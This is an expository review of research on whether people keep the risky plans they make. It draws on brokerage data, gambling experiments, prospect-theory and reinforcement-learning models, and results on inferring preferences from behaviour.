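Observing a person in different problems can help identify her reward function if her goals stay the same. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), even perfect knowledge of a person's policy in one problem does not determine the reward, but knowing her policies under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities does, up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for several people who have the same reward but face different transition probabilities. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability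 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the experimenter chooses each new problem, and each observed policy rules out more reward functions.

In Knox and colleagues' example, a researcher would vary the chance of winning. A person for whom $r$ is 9 starts to take the risk at 53 percent, and one for whom it is 11 starts at 48 percent, so the researcher can infer $r$ from the point at which a person switches. Each further change in the odds then tests the model, because nothing is left to adjust.

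The two-stage gamble is a test of this kind. People commonly choose a sure 3,000 at the original odds and a chance at 4,000 when the odds are scaled down. An unconstrained reward function easily fits either choice alone, but no reward function defined on the final amounts fits both unless one of the choices was a mistake.

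## Do people carry out the risky plans they make?

Expected utility and learned reward functions describe a person by a set of preferences that stays the same from the first step to the last. No such set can describe people who regularly plan one thing and do another without learning anything relevant in between. If people evaluate whole plans as cumulative prospect theory describes, the theory predicts that they will depart from their plans and in which direction. To test this prediction, researchers need a record of what people planned as well as what they chose.

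### Traders who have to state when they would sell

*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) uses such a record from an online brokerage. The figures below come from the 2023 working-paper version. Whenever one of the brokerage's 187,521 traders opened a position, they had to set a loss limit and a gain limit at which it would close automatically. They could move the limits later or close the position by hand. Between June 2013 and August 2015, the traders opened 15.6 million positions, mostly leveraged bets on exchange rates, and held half of them for less than about four hours.

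A trader who sets her loss limit closer than her gain limit plans to stop early after losses and carry on after gains. Heimer and colleagues call this a loss-exit plan. It was the most frequent plan for 46 percent of traders, while 32 percent mostly planned the opposite and 22 percent mostly kept the brokerage's default of equal distances. The lead is smaller when positions are counted instead of traders, at 39 percent against 34. The field data therefore only modestly support the idea that people typically plan this way.

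The evidence that traders depart from their plans is much stronger. They most often moved the loss limit further away when a position was losing, and closed the position by hand before it reached the gain limit when it was gaining. Positions that began with a loss-exit plan showed almost the same pattern. With leverage included, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points further away than its loss limit. At closing, the loss limit was 5.5 points further away than the gain limit. Fewer than 40 percent of positions closed at a loss, but the losses were much larger than the gains.

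A trader may have good reasons to move a limit, such as news about the currency. She also knew from the start that she could move it, so the limit may never have been a serious plan. An experiment can rule out both explanations.

### The same bet with and without a binding plan

In the main experiment, 295 people recruited online could stake 50 cents on an even chance of doubling or losing it. One group of 97 could bet only once. A second group of 99 could make up to 26 bets and decided after each whether to continue. The remaining 99 could also make up to 26 bets, but first set a gain limit and a loss limit at which the game would end automatically.

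With binding limits, 94 of the 99 people took the first bet. Without binding limits, 81 did. Acceptance of the single bet was at least 20 percentage points lower than in either other group. Of the 94 people who started with limits, 84 percent had a loss-exit plan and 7 percent had the reverse. Their average gain limit was $7.99 and their average loss limit was $4.20.

The cleanest comparison is between people who won the first bet and people who lost it, because luck alone decides the result. Under the stated plans, winning made a person 12 percentage points more likely to continue beyond the third round, but among people who decided as they went, it made this 27 points less likely. The first result no longer had a statistically clear effect on their decisions from the seventh round on, so the reversal occurs mainly in the early rounds.

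The planners and players in this comparison are different people, so stating a plan could not influence the players' later choices. But people who would start only with binding limits are missing from the group that played without such limits. Heimer and colleagues therefore removed loss-exit planners at random until the two groups had the same number of starters, and the planned and actual distributions of winnings still differed.

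In another experiment, the same people planned and acted. The 149 participants set their limits before learning whether the limits would bind, so they had a reason to state the limits they wanted. Of those who were free to override their limits and reached one, 80.7 percent went on betting. This is close to direct evidence of broken plans, although the figure leaves out anyone who stopped before reaching their gain limit.

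### Which models predict the plan, the reversal and the demand for commitment

Heimer and colleagues worked out what several models predict for their experiment. A risk-averse expected utility maximiser refuses every fair bet, with or without a plan. Rank-dependent utility can explain why people plan to stop after losses. As in the three-bet casino, it cannot explain why they then treat gains and losses differently. Present bias doesn't explain the reversal either, because a person who puts extra weight on the present has no reason to continue after losing and stop after winning. If the state included the running total, a learned reward function could fit the plans or the behaviour, but not both.

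Cumulative prospect theory predicts both the plan and its reversal, as in Barberis's casino model, and also explains why people accept a bet more readily in a sequence than on its own. To test whether the chance of a large gain makes the plans attractive, Heimer and colleagues offered 148 other people a choice between a sure amount and two single lotteries. One lottery reproduced the skew of the planned winnings, and the other reproduced the skew of the actual winnings. About three quarters of people chose a lottery, and 77 percent of those who did chose the one modelled on the plans.

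Demand for commitment should come only from sophisticated people. As in the casino, they start the sequence only if their limits are binding. On this reading, the 13-point gap between the two groups with 26 bets is the share of people sophisticated enough to stay away.

However, in the later experiment people were just as willing to start when they could override their limits. A sophisticated person has no use for limits that can be overridden. Heimer and colleagues conclude that people have an illusion of commitment and overestimate how well a non-binding limit will restrain them. Another possible explanation is that setting limits makes people notice an attractive plan they would otherwise have missed. Either way, 13 percent is probably too high an estimate of full sophistication.

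After the first bet, 160 people set limits on their total gains and losses instead of simply deciding whether to bet again. The options were equivalent, but people again planned to stop early after losses, whether they had just won or lost. Prospect theory can accommodate this if people make a new plan whenever someone asks for limits, since 25 bets still leave room for a large gain. But then the form of the question determines whether they follow the plan, and an account based only on value and weighting curves doesn't describe that effect.

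### Sorting people into naive, resolute and sophisticated

An average reversal could hide many people who keep their plans. Several experiments therefore try to establish which type each participant belongs to.

In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2007) gave 50 students in York a two-stage gamble. With probability 0.25, the student reaches a choice between £30 for sure and a 0.8 chance of £50. Before the first stage, she can swap this gamble for one that pays £31 with probability 0.25 and £1 otherwise. Suppose she plans to take the chance of £50 but would prefer the £30 once she reaches the choice. If she is naive, she declines the swap and then takes the £30 if she reaches the choice, so she always ends up with £1 less than the swap would have paid. If she is resolute, she declines the swap and takes the chance of £50 as planned. If she is sophisticated, she accepts the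 swap.

The students faced three sets of four problems built on this idea and bid for the right to play each one. The bids help tell the types apart because a naive person overvalues a game in which she will later abandon her plan. Hey and Lotito then fitted rank-dependent utility to each student's 24 answers under each type and chose the type that fitted best.

In Hey and Panaccione's *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2009), 71 students in Rome divided €40 between two branches, left and right. One branch was drawn at random, and the student divided the money she had put on it between two further branches. A second draw determined which of these two amounts she won. The students faced 27 such problems with different odds and were paid for one of them. Suppose left has a 60 percent chance at every stage. With one plausible set of parameters, a naive and a resolute person both begin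 by putting €25.55 on left. If left is drawn, the resolute person puts €18.33 of this on left again, as planned, but the naive person now prefers an even split. A sophisticated person foresees that she will prefer an even split, so she puts only €20 on left at the start. Hey and Panaccione also allow for a myopic type, who treats each stage as if it were the last.

In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues used a similar task in Bari, but students had to judge the probabilities themselves from a box of squares that flickered between two colours. In their model, people can give weight to both the lowest and the highest probability they consider possible, and expected utility is a separate type.

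| Study | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated | Myopic | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito, 50 students | 50% | 40% | 10% | – | – |
| Hey and Panaccione, 71 students | 13% | 55% | 23% | 10% | – |
| Caferra and colleagues, 58 paid students | – | 36% | 2% | 5% | 57% |

These shares are hard to reconcile if they measure a stable trait. Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Hey and Lotito's students spent 15 minutes on each set of problems and could practise as often as they liked. Hey and Lotito suspect that this gave the students time to choose a strategy and decide to keep to it, which would explain why so many appear resolute. Sophistication is also easier in some tasks than in others. To take a way out, a person has to foresee one choice, whereas to divide €40 correctly, she has to work out how she would later divide every possible amount.

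The statistical methods also leave some people's types uncertain. Hey and Lotito classify one student as naive, although their own formula gives a 34 percent probability that she is naive and 33 percent for each of the other two types. Hey and Panaccione also apply a stricter test, which requires the best type to fit significantly better than the others at the 5 percent level. Under that test they can classify only 36 of the 71 students, 22 of them as resolute. In their simulations, the method misclassifies myopic people about 30 percent of the time.

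The figures of Caferra and colleagues need even more care. Expected utility uses two parameters and the other types use four, so the penalty for extra parameters favours expected utility when the fits are close. The sophisticated model's log-likelihood is almost always within a few points of expected utility's, so a sophisticated student would usually be classified under expected utility. The estimates for the resolute type also seem faulty. The resolute model includes something very close to expected utility as a special case, so it should never fit much worse. Yet for the first student listed, its log-likelihood is −420, compared with −153 for expected utility. For 18 of the 58 paid students, all four fitted parameters of the resolute model are identical to two decimals, which suggests that the search for the best fit got stuck. The true share of resolute students could well be higher than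 36 percent.

The experiment also included 58 unpaid students, of whom 24 percent were classified as resolute, compared with 36 percent of the paid group. With groups of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also mean that money encourages people to follow a plan.

None of the three experiments recorded a plan, so "resolute" means that a student's later choices fit the weights she would have applied at the beginning. She might have resisted a temptation to change her mind, or she might have followed a rule of thumb based on the overall odds and never felt tempted.

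The disagreement with Heimer and colleagues may therefore be smaller than it looks. Their players could see after every bet how far ahead or behind they were, and how they departed from their plans depended on whether they were winning or losing. In the allocation tasks, chance rules out some possibilities along the way, but nobody wins anything until the end, and the models fitted to the data have no reference point. People might keep to a plan when chance only rules out some possibilities, but abandon it after winning or losing money.

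### Which assumption fails

In 1998, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden tried to find out where in a two-stage problem people depart from expected utility. They gave different groups versions of a common-ratio problem that each differed in only one respect. According to Heimer and colleagues, the experiment tested four principles, including separability and reduction, which Hammond's theorem also assumes. The third, timing independence, requires a person to make the same choice whether she commits before the chance event or decides after it. The fourth, frame independence, requires that a choice made in advance not depend on how the problem describes it.

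Only timing independence failed, which corresponds to a failure of dynamic consistency in Hammond's theorem. This result is consistent with people being naive, but not with most people being resolute, because resolute people behave the same way at both times and violate separability instead.

This result also differs from Kahneman and Tversky's in a similar problem, where most people who chose in advance did not reduce the compound gamble at all. A comparison between groups can miss a modest violation, so the three principles that passed may not hold exactly. This experiment has an advantage over the studies of types because it requires no assumptions about the shape of anyone's utility or weighting curve. But like the allocation tasks, it did not let people win or lose anything before they chose.

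### Where the reference point goes after a win or a loss

In Heimer and colleagues' best account of the reversal, the reference point stays at the amount a person started with until she stops playing. The reversal comes from changes in her distance from that point as she wins or loses money. They report that the predictions fail if the reference point resets with each new bet, and also if people simply fail to foresee that their reference point will move.

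How much the rule matters is easiest to see with a single even bet of 10 and the 1992 median parameters. The table gives the value of betting minus the value of stopping, on a scale where a gain of 10 is worth 1:

| Situation | Reference point stays at the start | Reference point resets after each result | Reference point is a goal of +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier bet | −0.60 | −0.60 | +0.37 |
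| After winning 10 | −0.23 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| After losing 10 | +0.37 | −0.60 | +0.23 |

If the reference point stays at the start, a person refuses the bet at first but takes it after a loss, because it could get her back to even. After a win she still refuses, but by a smaller margin, since losing would only return her to where she began. If the reference point resets, earlier results make no difference. If she has a goal of +10, she bets until she reaches it.

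Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson described two effects in 1990 that resemble the first column. People take more risk after a loss if the gamble gives them a chance to recover it (the break-even effect), and more risk after a gain, as if they were playing with the house's money (the house-money effect). Thierry Post and colleagues found in 2008 that contestants on the television show "Deal or No Deal", which offers large prizes, became less risk-averse both after bad luck had ruined their expectations and after good luck had exceeded them. A reference point that lags behind events can explain both changes. The house-money effect may also have influenced the main experiment of Heimer and colleagues, because they gave people the money they then bet with. When they described the choice without an endowment, acceptance of the single bet fell to 24 percent, but the differences between the groups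 remained about as large.

Other studies found that people take less risk after losses. Alex Imas, who co-wrote the brokerage study, proposed in 2016 that the effect of a loss depends on whether it has been realised. People consider a paper loss together with the next gamble and try to recover it. Once they realise the loss, their reference point moves and they become more cautious. This corresponds to moving from the first column of the table to the second, and Imas's experiments show the predicted change.

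Later work found that the loss-chasing part of this account does not hold for every gamble. Heimer and colleagues cite experiments by Kirby Nielsen and by Christoph Merkle, Jan Müller-Dethard and Martin Weber in which people no longer chased losses when the gambles had negative skew, meaning a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss. A rule about realised losses does not predict this alone. Probability weighting can explain it, because people overweight unlikely outcomes and the unlikely outcome in these gambles is the large loss.

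Earlier results also affect choices when nothing encourages people to keep a running account. Brooks and Sokol-Hessner (2020), in *Quantifying the immediate computational effects of preceding outcomes on subsequent risky choices*, combined four studies in which people repeatedly chose between an even gamble and a sure amount and saw each result before the next choice. People knew the odds, and earlier results did not help predict later ones. They estimated that someone who would otherwise be indifferent between the two options takes the gamble 35 percent of the time after gaining $20 and 65 percent of the time after losing $20.

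The results after losses fit a fixed reference point, but the results after gains do not. In the table, a win makes the next bet less unattractive, whereas these participants became more cautious after larger gains and gave potential losses more weight. Sure payments and gambling wins did not have measurably different effects, and no effect remained after two further choices. A reference point fixed at the start of the session would not produce effects that fade so quickly. The cause seems to be more temporary, and Brooks and Sokol-Hessner model it by letting loss aversion and the general inclination to gamble change with each result.

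A person can also take different risks after wins and losses without changing her preferences. In Jarecki and Rieskamp's *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals*, 59 people made five choices between a safer and a riskier gamble and were paid only if their points reached a target. Under this rule, people should take more risk when they are behind and less when they are ahead. Participants adjusted to the target, choosing the riskier gamble 17 to 29 percent of the time when the target was low and 75 percent of the time when it was high. When one option was better than the other, 75 percent of their choices were optimal.

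Jarecki and Rieskamp compared the optimal strategy, with some random error, against prospect theory with a moving reference point. The reference point is the number of points still needed divided by the number of choices left. A player who needs 22 more points from four choices has a reference point of 5.5. If she then wins 10, she needs 12 from three choices, and the reference point falls to 4. She is now more likely to see an outcome as a gain and play safe.

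Jarecki and Rieskamp fitted both models to the five-choice games, where the optimal strategy did slightly better after the penalty for parameters. They then used the fitted models to predict 32 separate choices in which people imagined themselves partway through a game. Prospect theory predicted best for 37 of the 59 people, the optimal strategy for 11 and pure guessing for another 11. This supports prospect theory's moving reference point, because its rule had no parameter of its own to adjust. But the 32 choices were unpaid and led to no further play, so people had less reason to plan ahead. Both models explain why a player takes more risk when she falls behind, but only the optimal strategy does so with one fixed objective that never leads her to break a plan.

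### Recording the plan and the action of the same person

Changes in risk-taking after wins and losses therefore don't establish that people have abandoned a plan. Researchers need to know the plan to show that, and Hey and Lotito explain why it is hard to observe. People have no reason to state a plan honestly if nothing obliges them to carry it out, but if the experimenter enforces it, they no longer make a later choice to compare with it. Asking people about their plans may also lead them to plan when they otherwise wouldn't have.

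According to Heimer and colleagues, participants in two earlier two-round experiments planned to bet more after a gain than after a loss, while those in a third planned the reverse. In all three, people actually took more risk after a loss. Some of the plans were not binding, and some of the experiments forced everyone to take the first gamble. Two rounds also give people little room to plan for a small chance of a large gain.

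The 149 people in the experiment had reason to state their limits honestly, because they did not yet know whether the limits would bind. A stronger test would have everyone play many rounds under this procedure and record each person's limits and later choices. A second group would play without ever stating a plan, to show how much being asked for one changes behaviour. With enough rounds per person, researchers could also see whether the same people break their plans every time, which would test the types directly instead of inferring them from a fitted model.

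Modellers would have to write down their rules for the reference point before the experiment, since a modeller who chooses the rule afterwards can explain almost any reaction to a win or a loss. The experimenter could then create situations in which the rules lead to different predictions. For example, halfway through the game she could make half the players pay their losses and leave the other players' losses on paper. If both groups override their loss limits equally often, the reference point has stayed at the start. If only the players with paper losses override their limits, Imas's rule is the better one. If the reference point resets after every bet, neither group should chase its losses.

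## Risk preference, or limits on planning and learning?

The players in Jarecki and Rieskamp's game took more risk when they fell behind because the payment rule made it sensible, not necessarily because they liked risk. Similarly, someone who turns down a good gamble may dislike risk, but she may also have failed to think far enough ahead or misjudged the odds. These explanations lead to different predictions. A risk preference should carry over to a new problem, a planning limit should matter less in a shorter problem, and a mistaken belief should go away once someone corrects it.

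### One refusal with three explanations

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of red and blue balls. A person can take £4 and leave, or wait one step and then draw a ball, which pays £12 if it is red and nothing if it is blue. The draw is worth £6 on average, so someone who maximises expected money waits. Three other people take the £4:

- One dislikes risk. With square-root utility, the draw is worth 1.73 to her and the £4 is worth 2.
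- One looks only one step ahead. Taking the money pays 4 at the next step and waiting pays 0.
- One has seen too many blue balls and puts the chance of red at 30 percent, which makes the draw worth £3.60.

Their choices differ only when the problem changes:

| Person | Original problem | Draw happens at once | A sure £6 replaces the draw | Blue pays instead of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes risk | Takes £4 | Takes £4 | Waits | Takes £4 |
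| Looks one step ahead | Takes £4 | Draws | Takes £4 | Takes £4 |
| Misjudges the odds | Takes £4 | Takes £4 | Waits | Waits |

An experimenter who can make all these changes can tell the three people apart. Most experiments make only one or two, so researchers have to rely on the fitted model to draw the remaining distinctions.

### A search that stops at a large loss

The clearest evidence for limits on planning comes from a task without risk. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two buttons. Every move led to a known box and won or lost a known amount. Participants started from a random box and made two to eight moves, trying to earn as much as possible. On half the trials, they had to enter the whole sequence before seeing any of it happen. Eight moves allow 256 sequences, too many to check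 one by one.

The largest gain was always 140. The largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. Huys and colleagues suspected that people stop thinking about a sequence when they come to the large loss, and so never notice a gain that lies behind it. They call this pruning, and model it with a small change to the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+(1-g)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here $g$ is the probability that the person stops looking ahead after this move and counts everything later as zero. A separate, usually higher, probability applies after a large loss. A constant $g$ is equivalent to a constant discount factor of $1-g$. Fitting a discount function will therefore make someone who stops thinking ahead after a few moves look impatient, even though the whole sequence takes only moments.

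A model in which people search every sequence to the end predicted 77 percent of choices. The best model included both kinds of pruning and an attraction to boxes that had given high rewards in the past, and it predicted 91 percent. For 40 of the 46 participants, the estimated probability of stopping the search was higher after a large loss than elsewhere.

Loss aversion is the obvious alternative to pruning as an explanation. If a loss of 100 comes before a gain of 140, a person who prunes considers only the loss and values the path at −100. Someone who searches to the end but counts the loss as 240 also arrives at −100. Only the second person responds to changes in the later gain. Huys and colleagues fitted models with both features. People weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but pruning still improved the fit, while adding loss aversion to the best model did not.

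Pruning was not a sensible way to save effort either. In the group with a loss of 140, it did not lower the best total people could earn, since an equally good sequence always avoided the loss. In the group with a loss of 70, it lowered that total substantially, but people pruned about as much.

Planning depth also changes with practice. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a two-player game of four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board. They fitted a model that searches promising moves first, drops poor ones and sometimes overlooks features of the board. More experienced players searched deeper, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on mobile phones. Eluchans and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, report that people also tend to plan about as far as a task requires. A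 depth estimated in one task may therefore transfer to another no better than a fitted curve for risk preference.

### Learning more from disappointments

Planning limits matter even when people know everything about a problem. In many tasks, people also have to learn what their actions lead to, and how they learn can make them look risk-seeking or risk-averse.

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, asked 30 young adults to play a stockbroker. At each step, players invested 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros in a stock, saw the price change and moved to one of seven states, depending on the amount invested. They returned to the start after three decisions and played 80 such rounds. Investing 2 or 3 euros every time led along the best path, which had an expected return of 90 per round. Investing 0 or 1 led along the worst path, which lost 9.75 on average but varied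 less. Seventeen players mostly took the best path, six mostly took the worst and seven had no clear preference.

Standard learning models keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of each action's value and move it a little towards each new result. Shen and colleagues pass the surprise through a curve $u$ first:

$$e=r+\beta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+u(e)$$

The surprise $e$ is positive when things went better than the player expected. The simplest curve has one slope $k_+$ for good surprises and another, $k_-$, for bad ones. For the draw from the bag, the estimate then settles around the point where the two kinds of surprise balance:

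$$\tfrac12\,k_+(12-Q)=\tfrac12\,k_-\,Q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q=\frac{12\,k_+}{k_++k_-}$$

If she adjusts twice as much after disappointments, $Q$ is 4, and she is indifferent between the draw and the sure £4. She can be described as risk-averse or as learning more from bad news, and the equation is the same. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to tell her the odds and see whether she is still cautious.

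The model with a curved $u$ fitted the players' choices much better than the alternatives. Its Bayesian score was 500 points lower (better) than that of standard learning, whereas a model that applied utility to the rewards themselves improved on standard learning by only 23 points. All three had an adjustable discount factor, so they allowed for some short-sightedness, but none planned ahead using a map of the states.

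Shen and colleagues regard the fitted curves as consistent with prospect theory because, for most players, the effect of a surprise grew more slowly as the surprise got larger, in both directions. This pattern matches the shape of the theory's value curve. However, the implied probability weights contradict Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve for gains. If $u$ is a square root on both sides, an outcome with a 10 percent chance has a weight of only 0.012, compared with 0.186 on the 1992 curve. The players thus behaved as if they underweighted rare good results.

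That difference may come from how people learn the odds. *Probability Distortion Depends on Choice Sequence in Rhesus Monkeys* reports that the animals overweighted low probabilities when different gambles alternated and underweighted them when the same gamble was repeated. A curve that reverses with the order of the gambles is hard to regard as a fixed taste. Monkeys are an imperfect guide to people here because, as *The description–experience gap* points out, they cannot be told the odds. They have to learn what each symbol means from results.

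Past results affect people's choices even when they have been told the odds. In *Dynamic prospect theory*, Tymula, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined prospect theory with learning from surprises and tested the combined model on monkeys and humans. According to the University of Tsukuba's *Unexpected Wins in Both Humans and Monkeys Increase Risk Taking*, 70 people chose repeatedly between two lotteries with stated odds. After a result above the expected value of the lottery they had picked, they behaved as if the next lottery were more likely to pay. The change was in how they weighted probabilities, not in how they valued the rewards. The combined model described their choices better than either prospect theory or the learning model alone.

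The stated odds did not depend on earlier results, so there was nothing to learn. It is therefore more likely that people were applying a learning habit where it had no use than that their preferences changed from one choice to the next. The direction of the effect is less certain, because Brooks and Sokol-Hessner's participants gambled less after larger gains. The two tasks differed, but no single rule for how a win affects the next choice yet explains both findings.

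### How long to pump a balloon

Psychologists often measure risk-taking with a task in which a person pumps up a balloon on a screen. Each pump adds points, and she can stop and keep them at any time, but if the balloon bursts she loses what it has earned. In the usual version the bursting point is equally likely to be any pump from 1 to 128. A plan to stop after $n$ pumps at 10 points each then earns

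$$10\,n\times\frac{128-n}{128}$$

on average, which is highest at 64 pumps, with 320 points. Looking one pump ahead is enough to find this stopping point, because the expected gain from another pump only falls as the balloon grows. When people stop early, short-sighted planning is therefore not the cause. They may dislike risk or misjudge the balloon.

Wallsten, Pleskac and Lejuez (2005) compared a series of models that include both. In the best one, people choose a target before each balloon, wrongly treat every pump as equally dangerous, and revise their estimate of the danger between balloons in line with Bayes' rule. If $q$ is the believed chance of surviving a pump and points have the value $x^{\alpha}$, the best target is

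$$n=\frac{\alpha}{-\ln q}$$

A person who values points linearly and believes that each pump has a 3.4 percent chance of bursting the balloon stops at 29 pumps, as does a person with an $\alpha$ of 0.47 who believes the chance is 1.6 percent. One balloon cannot distinguish these two people, but many balloons can, because experience should change the belief and leave $\alpha$ unchanged. Wallsten and colleagues also found that the parameters for how people value outcomes correlated with the risks participants reported taking outside the laboratory, which suggests that those parameters reflect preference at least in part.

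Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred a reward function from the behaviour instead. Their 23 students in Beijing each pumped 30 balloons. They averaged 29 pumps per balloon, which understates how far they meant to go, because about a quarter of the balloons burst first. The reward was a weighted sum of 11 features, such as the number of pumps so far and whether the previous balloon had burst at the same point. The half who pumped more gave more weight to the current number of pumps, while the more cautious half gave more weight to where earlier balloons had burst or ended.

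A reward for avoiding the point where the last balloon burst is an odd description of what people want, because it means that the student dislikes that number of pumps for its own sake. More likely, she thinks the next balloon will burst there too. Liu and colleagues assume that people act almost optimally for some reward, so their method attributes the effects of a mistaken belief to the reward. They tested the fitted rewards on held-out balloons but did not compare them with any other model, including that of Wallsten and colleagues.

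### Risk aversion that looks like habit

A modeller can also make the opposite mistake, attributing choices to learning when they come from a dislike of risk. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) found signs of this in a widely used experiment, the two-step task. On each of 200 trials, a participant chooses between two pictures. Each picture can lead to either of two further pairs of options, one 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. The participant then chooses from that pair and either wins or doesn't. The chance of winning drifts separately for each of the four final options, so participants have to keep learning.

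Gagne and Dayan describe risk aversion by conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance. For a chosen share $c$, it is the average of the worst $c$ of outcomes. At a $c$ of 1 it is the ordinary average, and as $c$ approaches 0 it becomes the worst possible outcome. A formula that also works for gambles with a few separate outcomes is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_c(Z)=\max_{\nu}\Big\{\nu-\tfrac1c\,E\big[\max(\nu-Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

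The worst three quarters of draws from the bag are the half that pay nothing and another quarter that pay £12. Their average is £4, so a person with a $c$ of 0.75 is indifferent between the draw and the sure £4, like the person who learns twice as much from disappointments.

In the fitted model, a participant estimates each option's chance of winning and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. Her uncertainty about an option grows while she doesn't choose it. If she dislikes uncertainty, she keeps choosing a familiar option after its results turn bad. In a simulation, a risk-neutral chooser switched on trial 10, while uncertainty-averse choosers with a $c$ of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 switched on trials 11, 12 and 13, respectively. A standard model has no term for this caution, so it accounts for the delay with slow learning or a habit of repeating the last choice.

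Gagne and Dayan refitted the choices of the 792 people in an earlier online study who had responded on every trial. The model with CVaR had a slightly better (lower) average Bayesian score than one with only expected values, 368.8 against 371.5. It scored better for 40 percent of participants, many of whom had a $c$ below 0.2. For the risk-averse participants, it also gave higher learning rates and less habit than the expected-value model.

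The average improvement is small, and the simpler model was good enough for most people. The word "risk" can also mislead, because the model here mostly measures a dislike of not knowing the odds. Each final choice can only win or not win, and with a single prize and known odds, everyone should pick the option with the better chance, whatever they think of risk. When Gagne and Dayan simulated data from the fitted model and estimated $c$ again, the rank correlation between the true and recovered values was 0.71, which is good enough for comparing groups but rough for judging one person.

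### Why the measure breaks plans

Like probability weighting, maximizing CVaR can lead people to abandon a plan. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, a person with a $c$ of 0.1 can accept a sure −4 or take a chance. If she takes the chance, she receives 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise, she chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

Before she starts, the worst tenth of outcomes is the branch with the second choice. If she plans to gamble there, the branch's average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, which is better than the sure 0. But if she applies a $c$ of 0.1 again when she arrives, the worst tenth of the gamble is −2, so she takes the sure 0.

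One way to keep the plan is to change $c$ as events unfold. The second choice already lies within the worst tenth, so she judges it with a $c$ of 1, as a risk-neutral person would. She then takes more risk after bad luck, just as she planned. An observer with no record of the plan could mistake this for chasing losses.

The other way is to apply CVaR at every stage, as in nested probability weighting. The result is again consistent, but extreme caution can build up. Gagne and Dayan add a series of unlikely steps to the example that end in a loss of 5. Viewed from the start, this loss has a probability of 1 in 10,000. But at each stage it falls in the worst tenth of what comes next, so it determines the value of every earlier stage, and the person accepts the sure loss of 4 to avoid it.

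The two-step task cannot show which of these versions people follow, since all three fit the 792 participants equally well. Gagne and Dayan propose a task that could. A player on a grid can walk right to a reward of 3, or left to give up and take a penalty of 2. The player may also slip towards a drop that carries a penalty of 15. When $c$ is 0.18, someone who keeps the original plan heads for the reward from every square. Someone who applies the same $c$ afresh on each square sets out for the reward but turns back after a slip, and someone who nests the measure gives up at the start. These predictions come from simulations and have not yet been tested with people.

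### Risk aversion as a way to make money grow

A more ambitious claim is that much of what economists call risk aversion is neither a preference nor a mistake. Consider a coin toss that raises a person's wealth by 50 percent on heads and cuts it by 40 percent on tails. Wealth grows by an average of 5 percent per toss, but one head and one tail together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 tosses, someone who began with 1,000 kroner typically has about 5. The average is about 131,000 because a few outcomes are extremely large.

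A person who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over time should therefore judge such gambles by the logarithm of wealth. If gambles add or subtract fixed amounts, she should judge them by the amounts themselves. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people switch between the two. The 18 participants received 1,000 kroner on each of two days. On one day, nine images each added or subtracted a fixed amount, and on the other, nine images each multiplied wealth by a fixed factor, from about a half to about two. Participants watched the images change their wealth and then made 312 choices between pairs of images, without seeing the results. Ten randomly chosen results counted towards their pay.

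Meder and colleagues fitted a utility function with one parameter for risk aversion, which is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. The most likely values were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. The parameter rose by an average of 1.001, almost exactly the predicted change, and every participant's pair of values was closer to the growth prediction than to no change. A model based on growth also did better than prospect theory or a utility function that was the same on both days.

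These rival models could not change their parameters between days, so their poorer performance shows that behaviour changed, but not why. A simpler explanation may be that people ranked the nine images from worst to best and picked the pair with the higher average rank. The additive amounts were equally spaced, and the multiplying factors were equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, so a person using this rule would look linear on the first day and logarithmic on the second without considering growth. An experiment with uneven spacing on these scales would separate the two explanations.

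The theory itself faces an older objection. In 1971 Paul Samuelson argued, against earlier advice to maximise growth, that a long sequence of gambles does not make growth the right goal for everyone. Someone who cares about average wealth should accept the coin toss every time, and someone more cautious than logarithmic utility implies should refuse some gambles that would make their wealth grow in the long run. Preferring the typical result to the average is itself a risk preference. Meder and colleagues do not claim that their result holds beyond their participants and task.

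### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from errors

All these experiments take it for granted that participants want the money. Without some such assumption, the attempt to separate what people want from how they compute fails altogether. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy:

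$$\pi=p(R)$$

For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. So even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation doesn't rule out any goal. This problem is more severe than the one with learned rewards, where the analyst at least knew how people turn rewards into choices.

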